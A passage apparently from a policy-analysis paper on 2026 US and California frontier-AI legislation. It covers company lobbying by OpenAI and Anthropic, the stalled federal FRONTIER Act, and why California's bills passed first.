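OpenAI also prepared for the next policy window much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August, some of them repackaged, to release after the midterms. The proposals included mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. Lehane was looking beyond the lame-duck session to the 2028 presidential candidates, who would need something to say about AI.

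Anthropic's position also became more demanding during the autumn, at least in public. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and some state laws would be overridden. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

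In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He also said Anthropic had voluntarily started working with embedded evaluators. The SAFE draft contains versions of most of these ideas.

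The overlap does not prove that Anthropic shaped the draft, since researchers and campaigners had proposed similar measures. But companies' ideas were reaching legislators. In his September essay, Schiff welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation and named independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions. The episode supports Khanal and colleagues' view of technology companies as policy entrepreneurs. It fits less well with the idea that companies use that role only to weaken rules, because some of the proposals companies endorsed in November were stricter than the bill Congress had received in July.

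### Why California finished first

California's bills had been in the Legislature for eighteen months when the session ended, and Newsom then had until the end of September to decide on them. The FRONTIER Act reached Congress only just before the August break, in an election year. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to committee on July 23 and was still there in early September.

California's politics were also simpler. Democrats controlled both houses and the governor's office, whereas most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes and therefore support from both parties. Congress, unlike California's legislature, also had to decide whether to override state laws. That was a serious obstacle because many companies wanted a single national standard, while safety groups and some conservatives wanted to protect state laws.

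Finally, the California bills placed few burdens on developers, and OpenAI supported bills on the same subjects. Downs would have expected them to pass more easily than a bill that could stop a company from releasing its main product. New York's legislature passed a ban on risky releases in 2025, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but amendments agreed with Governor Hochul removed it.

California will soon face a choice closer to the federal one. On December 7, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The shutdown plans resemble a part of SB 1047 that California dropped after the veto. Unlike SB 813 and AB 1405, these bills were introduced after the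 incidents. They would have to pass by July 2028 to fall within the two-year limit.
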